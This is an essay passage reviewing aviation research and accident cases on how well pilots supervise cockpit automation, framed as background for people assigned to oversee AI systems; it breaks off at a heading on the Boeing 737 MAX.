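# Supervising automation as a skill distinct from doing the task

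## What does a person do when supervising automation?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when necessary, instead of performing the task directly. Operators of power stations and chemical plants work this way, as do airline pilots for most of a flight. Researchers have studied supervisory control since the 1960s, and much of their evidence comes from aviation, where highly trained people have worked with capable automation for over forty years. An overseer, the person an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and intervene, now does this kind of work too. Skill at a task may not carry over to supervising a machine that does it, because the two are different activities, even though it seems sensible to give supervisory jobs to people who can already do the task themselves.

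A pilot hand-flying an airliner that is climbing to 10,000 feet watches the altimeter, starts to lower the nose a couple of hundred feet early, reduces thrust to keep the speed from running away, and trims the aircraft until it stays level without pressure on the controls. The pilot sees or feels the effect of each movement within seconds and corrects any mistake by hand. A pilot using the autopilot dials 10,000 into a panel, selects a climb mode and then touches nothing. Near the target, the autopilot switches from climbing to capturing the altitude and then to holding it, and a small display shows each change as an abbreviation. The pilot has to know that a change is due, see that it has happened, and notice if it has not before the aircraft flies through 10,000 feet. This uses almost none of the skill of levelling off by hand, although the pilot may need all of that skill a moment later.

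### The automated cockpit and its modes

The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces, and the autothrottle adjusts engine thrust. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route and steers the aircraft along it through the autopilot and autothrottle. Pilots type the route in on a keyboard unit, and when air traffic control wants a change at short notice, they dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, into a separate panel (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). The mode display, which pilots call the flight mode annunciator, shows what the automation is currently set to do. Crude autopilots date back to the mid-1930s. The full combination, with computer screens in place of dials, reached passenger aircraft with the Boeing 767 in 1982, according to Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human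 Error*.

A system's mode determines how it responds to a given input or situation. In one mode, an autopilot holds a compass heading and flies straight on when the stored route bends. In another, it follows the route. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the system is in, what that mode does and what it will change to next. A pilot makes a mode error by taking an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another, such as turning the heading knob and expecting a turn while the aircraft is following the stored route. Modes are harder to track because, as Sarter and Woods point out, the system also changes mode by itself. These uncommanded mode changes happen when the system reaches a target or when a protection limit comes into play, for example when a climb is so steep that the aircraft loses too much speed.

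### Five functions

The standard account of the supervisor's work comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare the human supervisor of a machine with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions, leaves the details to others and receives summaries. They divide the work into a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing (or teaching) the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning.

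Planning means deciding what the computer should control and when it should stop. Pilots who fly by hand plan too, but they do not have to choose among several automatic ways of doing the same thing. In an incident report that Wiener reprints, a crew had to descend in time to cross a navigation point at 27,000 feet. The two pilots disagreed about how to make the computer start the descent early enough, and each suggested a trick that hand flying would not have taught them. The captain wanted to enter, falsely, that the anti-icing system would be on. The first officer wanted to enter a crossing point five miles short of the real one. The aircraft stayed level while they argued and retyped, and it crossed the point about 250 to 500 feet too high.

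Instructing requires the supervisor to express an intention in a form the machine accepts, and then to check that the entry matches that intention. Wiener watched a captain in Atlanta prepare a flight to Miami and enter the waypoint TEEPE where the clearance read TEPEE. TEEPE is also a waypoint, near Waco, Texas, so the computer routed the aircraft there. The crew caught the error because the line on the map display swung off to the west.

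Sheridan and Hennessy define monitoring as watching normal automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments along the way. A pilot flying by hand also monitors, but knows what should happen next because he or she has just caused it. A supervisor has to get that expectation from somewhere else. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses the "door open" button. A pilot flying by hand doesn't have to decide whether to take control, because he or she already has it.

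Learning means using experience to plan better next time. The supervisor is at a disadvantage here because, while monitoring and adjusting take place in a loop of seconds, the loop from learning back to planning is long, so new lessons are rare. The supervisor also has to learn about both the aircraft and the machine that flies it.

The cycle is a framework rather than a finding, and the nine experts at the workshop behind it concluded that no single model of supervisory control was yet adequate. Observations of crews broadly support the cycle. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that automated cockpits involve less physical work and more planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Sheridan and Hennessy say that the functions all depend, as any control does, on predicting the consequences of actions, including those the automatic controller starts.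 They add that part of this ability must lie in the supervisor's mental model, the internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to explain and predict its behaviour.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, makes the classic argument that the job designers usually leave to the human supervisor is nearly impossible to do.

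She argues that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over (or call someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not maintain. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the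 control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so the person taking over needs to be more skilled than average.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the owners installed a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether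 they look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place.

She sums this up as a paradox: automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone in continuous control can do. She suspected that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

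Very little of this rests on measurements of supervisors at work. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, which resemble work in a quiet control room at night much more than in a cockpit during an approach. Experiments would have to establish how fast skill fades and how much its loss harms supervision. Bainbridge's argument is mostly about operators losing practice in the task itself. She also addresses their understanding of the machine, asking that computers reach decisions by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow. If lost practice were the only problem, supervisors who kept up their practice should be well placed to supervise.

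### What is it doing now?

Airline pilots don't fit that view well. Those who moved to the new aircraft of the 1980s had years of experience in older cockpits, but the automation still puzzled them. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) followed Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines over three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload and errors. Three questions from that research are still remembered: what is it doing now, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

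A pilot can more easily tell what the automation is doing now than explain why it did something or predict what it will do next. Reading the mode display is often enough to tell what it is doing. To explain its actions, the pilot has to know the rules by which modes change, and to predict them, the pilot has to apply those rules to a future situation. Prediction is the most useful because it lets the pilot act before the aircraft does. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety body, wrote in a 2014 guide that a pilot with an accurate mental model can predict what the aircraft will do in a given mode, and that one who does not know what to expect from each mode cannot monitor at all (quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship*, 2020).

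When the prediction fails, the result is an automation surprise, in which automation that has not malfunctioned does something its supervisor did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when the system acts without having just received an instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is about to do. They also found that crews mostly discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays. The aircraft passes the point where it should have begun its descent, or flies through its target altitude, and by then there may be little time left to recover.

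Another report that Wiener reprints, about an approach to Atlanta, shows how small an action can change the autopilot's mode without the pilots noticing. The autopilot was following the radio beam that leads to the runway. The captain turned a knob to set the heading they would fly if they had to abandon the landing, and accidentally pushed it in far enough to make the autopilot hold its present heading instead. The mode display changed, but neither pilot noticed. The steering guidance still looked perfect because it now referred to the heading instead of the beam, and the aircraft drifted right, towards the path of traffic approaching a parallel runway. The first officer noticed only after the time to descend had passed. He looked at the mode display, disconnected the autopilot and steered back, just as the controller called to warn them.

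### Three abilities under one name

Nothing in the Atlanta report suggests that the crew flew badly or misunderstood heading hold. The first officer understood the situation as soon as he read the display, and he attributed the lapse to a lack of continuous cross-checking and to a knob with two functions. Supervisory skill must therefore include more than knowledge of the machine, and it helps to distinguish three abilities that can fail independently.

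System-specific understanding means knowing how one particular system behaves well enough to predict its next action and where it fails. Sustained attention is the ability to keep watching when there is usually nothing to see. Judgement about when to step in is the ability to tell a harmless oddity from the start of trouble, and to act neither too late nor so early that the automation is of no use. Training managers rated this judgement highly, and Woods and Sarter quote one as saying that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off".

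The three support one another. In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, asks the reader to imagine supervising a coffee maker through the night. Somebody who knows the exact sequence of states the machine goes through, and the conditions under which it might fail to move on, can set an alarm for just before each change and sleep in between. Somebody without that knowledge has to watch the machine constantly. Understanding therefore reduces the attention a supervisor needs, though as Atlanta shows, it cannot replace attention. Judgement also depends on understanding, because a supervisor who sees something odd has to guess whether the system will correct it by itself. But the supervisor also needs knowledge of the task to judge how dangerous the oddity is and how long there is to deal with it.

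Supervising automation involves domain competence, the knowledge and skill needed to do the task oneself, such as flying, diagnosing or programming. People can have this competence with or without understanding the particular automated system.

| | Weak system-specific understanding | Strong system-specific understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong domain competence** | A veteran captain in the first weeks on an unfamiliar automated aircraft | A captain who flies well and can say which mode comes next, and why |
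| **Weak domain competence** | A new plant operator who has never run the process by hand and knows the controller only from a procedures manual | An engineer who helped to build a flight management system but cannot fly |

Everybody would prefer the captain with both kinds of knowledge to the operator with neither. Choosing between the veteran new to the aircraft and the engineer who cannot fly is harder than it looks. Sarter and Woods allow that engineers may know a system in more theoretical detail than the people who operate it. But the training managers whom Woods and Sarter interviewed distinguished knowing how the automation works from knowing how to work it in different situations, and an engineer may have only the former. Knowledge of flying and knowledge of the automation also overlap, because it is hard to understand why a computer plans a descent as it does without knowing something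 about how aircraft slow down.

Either domain competence or understanding of the particular system may be the main limit on how well a person supervises automation. If domain competence is the limit, more practice at the task should make people better supervisors, and a machine doing their own job should seldom surprise experienced practitioners. If understanding of the system is the limit, even very experienced practitioners will keep being surprised until they learn how that machine behaves, and more practice at the task will help them little. An organisation choosing an overseer for an AI system that reads scans or writes software must likewise choose between someone who knows medicine or programming and someone who knows the system.

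## How well do experienced pilots understand their own automation?

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco to test how well they could operate, explain and predict its automation. Fourteen of the pilots already flew this type of aircraft for their airline. They averaged about 8,500 flying hours, including roughly 1,000 in cockpits with a flight management system. The other six averaged about 5,200 hours, all in older cockpits, and had almost finished training on the 737-300.

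The simulator had all the relevant instruments but did not move. An instructor in the second seat acted as the other pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer behind them recorded what the pilot did. Sarter and Woods had surveyed pilots and watched training courses to learn where people had difficulty with the flight management system, and they built the hour's flight around those difficulties. Each event tested routine work with the computer, understanding of the system, or mode awareness. If an event would have taken too long to simulate, the researchers described it during a quiet part of the flight and asked the pilot about it.

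Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any trouble with the routine tasks of changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude limits for points along the way. An examiner who tested only these tasks would have passed nearly everyone. But more than fourteen showed gaps on seven other tasks, most of which involved predicting the automation or dealing with something unusual.

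### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, each of the twenty pilots had to describe how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, select reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle.

To start the takeoff, the pilot pushes the throttles forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle then moves them to the takeoff thrust setting. Below 64 knots, it keeps driving them towards that setting. If the pilot pulls the throttles back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again, and the engines return to takeoff thrust while the pilot is trying to stop. At 64 knots, the autothrottle switches by itself to throttle hold, a mode in which it leaves the throttles where they are and the pilot can move them freely. The procedure that the sixteen pilots gave is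 therefore a mode error at 40 knots, although it would work at 70 knots, or at any speed with the autothrottle off.

Four of the twenty pilots said without a prompt that they would disconnect the autothrottle, but one of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Only three therefore gave both the right action and the right reason. When the researchers asked the other sixteen specifically about the autothrottle, three realised that they had forgotten it. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand "just in case".

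The pilots were describing what they would do, and some argued afterwards that they could still have held the throttles back. Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move would think of holding them. The pilots also had time to think about the question, which they would not have had during a real aborted takeoff.

### Predicting the next mode

The mode display shows the autothrottle's changes during takeoff, so a pilot who knows what it should show can check that the system is working. The two most important indications are the one for the drive to takeoff thrust and the one for throttle hold. These show whether the pilot can move the throttles freely. Only five of the twenty pilots expected both, twelve expected one, and three could not predict any. One pilot could give the whole sequence of indications for the takeoff, though that may be more than a pilot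 needs to know.

The pilots had similar trouble with landing. During an instrument approach, the autopilot follows one radio beam that marks the direction of the runway (the localizer) and another that marks the angle of descent (the glideslope). The researchers asked how the pilots would get out of this mode if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic. Three methods work: pressing the buttons for abandoning a landing, switching off the autopilot together with both sets of steering guidance, or retuning the radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven gave at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button a second time would switch the mode off. A pilot at real risk of a collision would have little time to try one method after another.

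The pilots' knowledge of automatic descents was also patchy. The flight management system can hold the aircraft to a calculated path, or it can hold a speed and let the path vary. Nine of the twenty pilots knew how it controls speed in a path descent, and eight knew how it does so in a speed descent. When the researchers made the glideslope signal fail at about 3,000 feet, its indications disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display. The delay was partly due to the display, because a missing symbol is easy to overlook.

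Some pilots knew the relevant facts but could not use them. Three of them understood how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not apply that knowledge to the aborted takeoff.

### What a thousand hours changed

Sarter and Woods found that, on most tasks, pilots who had flown the 737-300 in airline service did not do much better than those still in training. There were major differences on only three tasks.

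One task was to join a course that led away from a radio beacon, using the computer's lateral navigation mode. The computer always flies towards a point, never away from one, so the pilot has to create a point further along the course. All six newcomers and half of the fourteen experienced pilots had difficulty with this. Another task was to predict the uncommanded mode change that follows when a pilot selects too steep a rate of climb. All the newcomers and five of the experienced pilots were unable to do so. The widest gap was in programming a descent to an intermediate altitude to avoid traffic. All the experienced pilots could describe how to do it, but five of the six newcomers could not.

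Experience also made pilots better at operating the system. Five of the six newcomers entered a new target at least once and then forgot to activate the mode that would follow it. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. The experienced pilots were better at matching the method to the situation, too. Near the ground, nearly all of them joined the course from the beacon with a quick selection on the panel, while most of the newcomers chose a method that required looking down and typing.

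The 737-300 offers at least five ways to change altitude. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argue that a supervisor with many modes to choose from has to know more about the system and also keep track of which mode is active. After a thousand hours, the pilots seem to have learned a reliable set of methods for ordinary flights, but this experience did not make a major difference to their answers about the aborted takeoff or their predictions of the mode display.

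The groups had only six and fourteen pilots, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. It also compared pilots by their experience with this automation, and even the newcomers had thousands of hours of flying. The comparison is therefore better evidence about whether people come to understand a machine by using it than about whether flying skill helps them supervise it.

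### Explaining five surprises

For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe surveyed a much larger group of airline pilots. Their questionnaire described five automation surprises and asked the pilots to explain them. Of the 202 pilots who completed it, 178 gave usable answers. Their experience ranged from 205 to 20,500 flight hours. On average, the 97 captains had about 10,900 hours, including 9,400 in automated aircraft, and the 81 first officers had about 2,400, including 2,100 in automated aircraft.

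The questionnaire had two versions. All the pilots explained the event after takeoff, and half explained each of the other four. They could offer as many explanations as they liked, though most gave one or two. The researchers accepted an answer if it named a cause that could have produced the event, even if it did not describe how.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
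|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the localizer after a sharp turn towards it | It approached at too great an angle or speed, or too close to the station, for a normal turn | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had already begun to capture the old altitude and did not respond to the new one | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot does not turn the aircraft until it reaches a certain height | 48.3% | 32.0% |
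| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, and the computer kept the last good heading | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| Missed altitude limits during a programmed descent | The aircraft's position, height and speed did not allow it to meet them, and the computer's calculations were hidden | 21.3% | 60.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but these figures appear to be numbers of pilots rather than percentages.

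Mauro and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the automation's problems with those pilots meet when flying by hand. A pilot who approaches the localizer too fast and at too sharp an angle will also overshoot it unless he or she turns early or banks more steeply than usual. Pilots can therefore easily see that the autopilot has the same difficulty and may be unable to depart from its programmed rules. The events after takeoff and during the climb have no equivalent in manual flight. A pilot flying by hand can turn soon after takeoff, or decide to descend while levelling off. To explain why the autopilot does neither, a pilot has to remember a rule it follows. Understanding the runway change and the programmed descent requires knowing how the computer stores and uses data, most of which the pilot cannot see.

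This suggests that skill at the task helps a supervisor when the same problem would arise in doing the task by hand, and helps much less when the problem comes from how the machine works. But the localizer event was also the simplest of the five, and the two hardest involved the most complex part of the automation. Five events are too few to separate the effect of familiarity from that of complexity. An experiment could separate them by including complex events with close equivalents in manual flight and simple events with none.

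More experienced pilots did not give better explanations. Rank, years of flying, and total or recent flight hours did not predict performance, and the source of a pilot's automation training made no difference. Pilots with more automation experience did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Captains rated the flight management system as more predictable and understandable than first officers did, but they were no better at explaining it.

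The pilots' experience varied enough for a strong benefit to show, so this result is hard to dismiss. However, flight hours are a crude measure of skill, because two pilots with 10,000 hours may fly very differently. Some pilots also had to explain behaviour that did not apply to the aircraft they were flying at the time. Pilots' ideas about the automation mattered more than their hours, and those who considered the flight management system more predictable tended to explain the events better. This may be because the system is more predictable to someone who understands it.

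Explaining a surprise on paper is also different from anticipating it in flight. The pilots knew that something odd had happened and had time to work out why, but in the cockpit they would have had to notice it first.

### What pilots look at

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), by a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, describes an experiment designed to separate poor scanning from poor knowledge. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made an hour-long simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and afterwards tested their mental models of the automation.

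Several events during the flight required the pilots to keep track of the automation. For example, a controller directed the aircraft off its stored route, and the pilot then had to get the automation to follow the route again. The researchers also falsified the mode display three times to see whether anyone would notice. This is a good test because a pilot can recognise a false indication only by looking at it and knowing what it should show.

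The results confirmed that pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than they watched the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. At other times they saw the indication but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that showed too little about the system and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of its more complex modes.

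Pilots have good reason to watch the aircraft's speed and height closely, because these keep it safe, and looking at the mode display more often could take attention away from them. Looking also helps only a pilot who knows what to expect. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who enters an air pressure of 30.22 instead of 29.22, which puts the aircraft 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The wrong number looks normal on the display, so to catch it, a pilot must already know roughly what the pressure should be from the weather reports.

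Before the 747-400 results were available, Boeing had listed known gaps in pilots' knowledge. Mumaw reports that the list included how the automation manages the vertical path, how to tell what state it is in, which mode to use in a given situation and what its traps are. He says pilots learn a limited set of procedures but have no framework for reasoning about the system. The experienced pilots in the 737-300 study fit this description well.

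### Newer aircraft and a newer generation of pilots

More advanced automation may be harder to supervise. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) report on a study in which pilots flew a full simulated flight on the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because the Airbus automation was more autonomous and its parts more tightly linked. They regard the lack of mode awareness as a failure of coordination between people and machines, not merely a fault in the pilots.

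*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) reports a more recent NASA experiment, which tested whether nineteen first officers who flew a later version of the Boeing 737 could catch problems during a descent. The experiment did not repeat the questions from the 1990s. Most of the pilots had joined their airline within the past five years, but they were experienced, with a median of 7,000 flight hours, including 3,000 in modern cockpits.

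Each participant monitored while another pilot, who was secretly working with the researchers, flew the aircraft and made scripted mistakes. The four flights included fifteen problems, such as an unsuitable mode, a wrong altimeter setting and a false glideslope. To succeed, the participant had to recognise the problem and respond adequately, by speaking up or taking action. On average the pilots succeeded on 68% of the problems, although this includes two flights after an hour of monitoring training. The best pilot succeeded on 93% and the worst on 29%.

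Participants had the least success when the other pilot left the aircraft in its vertical navigation mode after this was no longer appropriate. Only five of the sixteen with a valid result dealt with the problem successfully. But all eighteen with a valid result coped with another mode problem, in which the other pilot failed to arm the approach mode. Mode problems therefore vary in difficulty, and the average success rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose. The failures also do not necessarily reflect poor understanding of the automation, since a participant might have known exactly what the mode would do but not noticed the problem, or hesitated to correct a colleague. The experiment does show that pilots with thousands of hours in automated aircraft still miss a substantial share of such problems when researchers create them deliberately.

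### Surprises in airline service

Automation surprises happen fairly often on real flights, but most do no harm. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) analyse 200 questionnaires from pilots in the Netherlands, who had a median of 7,500 flight hours. When asked to recall the last time they had wondered what the automation was doing or how it had got into a mode, 180 described such an event. The estimated frequency was about three surprises per pilot per year. In 90% of the events the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

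The pilots' own explanations are harder to interpret. They could name several causes for each event, and they blamed a system malfunction in 63% of events and a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19%. De Boer and Dekker take the 63% figure as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, because aviation equipment is so reliable. That is plausible, but nobody checked whether the equipment had failed.

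De Boer and Dekker also asked whether surprises come mainly from trusting the automation too much or from not understanding it in the situation at hand. They favour lack of understanding, partly because pilots cited excessive trust in only 38 cases, or 12%. That percentage appears to be a share of the 315 causes the pilots gave. The 38 cases would be 21% of the 180 events, about the same as the figure for lack of knowledge if that figure is also a share of events. The survey therefore supports their conclusion less than the published percentages suggest.

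Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 reports from 2012 in which American airline crews described unexpected behaviour by the automation. They could identify the trigger in 213 cases. In 66% of these, it was a pilot's error in operating the automation, and in 24% it was apparently a problem in the automation or another technical system. If the same proportions held among the Dutch pilots, many of their supposed malfunctions would have been normal behaviour that they did not understand. But the two groups may have experienced different kinds of events, and Trippe and Mauro could seldom confirm that equipment had failed.

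In about half of the cases involving pilot error, the crew accidentally triggered the unexpected behaviour while trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. More than half of all the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, when controllers often change instructions and pilots have the least time to work out how the computer has responded.

The two sources also differ on who notices the problem. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they noticed the surprise themselves, and none said a controller noticed it first. In the American reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of cases. When the aircraft had strayed from its course, controllers noticed first in 63% of cases. A survey of surprises that pilots remember will tend to miss events that somebody else had to point out to them, and neither source can count events that nobody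 noticed.

### All of these pilots could fly

The studies provide good evidence that being competent at a task is not enough to supervise its automation well. In the 737-300 study, sixteen qualified pilots left out a necessary step in stopping the aircraft. Similar gaps appear in simulators, questionnaires and incident reports, so the conclusion does not depend on any one method. Most of the pilots had also been trained on their automation, so even flying skill and ordinary system training together did not give them a reliable understanding of it.

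Supervising automation may still require domain competence. Every participant could fly an airliner, so a study of them can show that some lack system-specific understanding, but not how they would have performed without their knowledge of flying. Flight hours did not predict how well pilots explained surprises, but this may be because extra hours make little difference beyond a certain level of competence. A person below that level might be unable to supervise the aircraft at all.

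Flying skill also seems to have been useful. It probably helped pilots explain why the autopilot overshot the localizer. It also let them take over manually when the automation surprised them, which a supervisor who could not fly could not have done. In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise, the crew recovered by flying manually in 90 and continued to use some automation in the other 110.

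Knowledge of flying also helps pilots form the expectations that monitoring depends on. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten highly experienced pilots about difficult situations. In one, a controller keeps the aircraft at 31,000 feet past the point where it should have begun to descend, and it must still cross a later point at or below 16,000 feet. The pilots work out the last place from which they can comply using a rule of thumb based on how aircraft descend. They allow about three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, so they need about 45 miles. Once the descent begins, they expect the autopilot to hold a speed and then change mode as it nears the stored path, because they understand the automation. None of these studies tested anyone who knew the modes thoroughly but had never learned to fly, so they don't show how well such a person would have managed the descent.

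## What were supervisors missing in the accidents blamed on automation?

Accident investigators can show what happens when a supervisor misreads the automation in a real emergency, which no simulator study can do. They have recordings of the controls, and often of the voices in the cockpit, and can spend months or years reconstructing a few minutes. They usually find several causes. In the six cases below, the people in charge may have lacked domain competence, system-specific understanding or attention. They may also have lacked information that nobody had supplied and that even a diligent supervisor could not have learned.

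### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain ridge while descending on autopilot towards Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. A320 pilots used a single knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on which mode they had selected with a separate button. The crew planned an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a typical approach speed means losing about 900 feet a minute, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute. On the panel, the angle would have appeared as "-3.3" and the rate as "-33".

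*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes the accident report's finding that the crew commanded the steep descent unintentionally, because they believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode. Both pilots died, so investigators had to infer this belief, but the match between the two numbers makes it a good inference.

A pilot can know that a knob has two modes and still lose track of which one is active, so this error does not show that the pilots lacked that knowledge. The flight instruments also showed the excessive rate of descent, and any airline pilot can read them. Both pilots were new to the A320, so unfamiliarity may have contributed. But the clearest failure was of attention, on a panel that made the mistake easy to make and hard to see. Airbus later changed the display to show rates of descent with four digits.

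### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but the mode stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began the climb.

The first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot countered this by turning the whole horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface that the elevators are attached to, in the opposite direction. By the time the crew gave up the landing and applied full power, the stabiliser was set for a steep climb. The nose rose sharply, the aircraft stalled and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

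The first officer seems to have expected that pushing would overpower the autopilot or disconnect it. In go-around mode, pushing did neither. The crew knew which mode they were in, but not how to get out of it or what the autopilot would do if they pushed against it. Many pilots in the 737-300 study were also unsure how to leave the approach mode.

Japan's accident investigators faulted the crew's understanding, but also the design of the autopilot, the lack of a clear warning that the stabiliser was moving, the crew's training and the captain's delay in taking over. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the column, but the airline had not yet installed it. Rosenkrans reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later said conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot had contributed to the accident. Flying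 knowledge might also have helped, since student pilots learn early that having to push hard on the controls means the aircraft is out of trim.

### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, a Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of a San Francisco runway, and three passengers died. The pilot flying had flown more than 9,000 hours but only 43 on the 777, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), an early press report. An experienced 777 captain sat beside him, on his first flight as an instructor.

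The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal glidepath. The pilot selected flight level change mode to descend faster. This mode flies towards the altitude the crew has set, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In response, the autothrottle switched itself to hold mode, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

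At 500 feet, the airspeed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and nothing was going to stop the speed falling further. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 it needed. The airline's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing at that point. They noticed the low speed and height at about 200 feet. NTSB slides show that the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft was no longer capable of it.

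The pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the airline thought this was reasonable and argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to work that way. The NTSB found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle control speed in flight level change, and what happens when a pilot overrides the throttles during a descent in that mode. It concluded that he accidentally deactivated speed control because of a "faulty mental model". Twenty years earlier, the aborted-takeoff question in the 737-300 study had revealed a closely related gap in pilots' understanding.

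The crew could not easily have learned everything they needed. The NTSB listed inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training as a contributing factor. The trade publication AIN reports in *Asiana 214* that some of the airline's instructors did not understand the autothrottle very well either. The NTSB also noted that the 777 manuals did not mention one effect of switching off the flight directors, which display steering guidance. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same moment would have reset the autothrottle to a mode that maintained 137 knots. On visual approaches, the airline's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then one back on, but on this flight the two switches were never off together.

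But a pilot could see that the speed was too low and push the thrust levers forward without understanding any of this. The NTSB concluded that the pilot flying would most likely have done so if his training had given him more chances to fly the 777 by hand. It also criticised his training in visual approaches, and the crew had mismanaged the descent before the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed. So part of what the crew lacked was skill at flying the aircraft.

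Attention was also missing. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy connects this failure to the faulty mental model, because pilots who believe the autothrottle is holding the speed have less reason to check it. Inattention recorded in an accident report can therefore result from a misunderstanding of the system.

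### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

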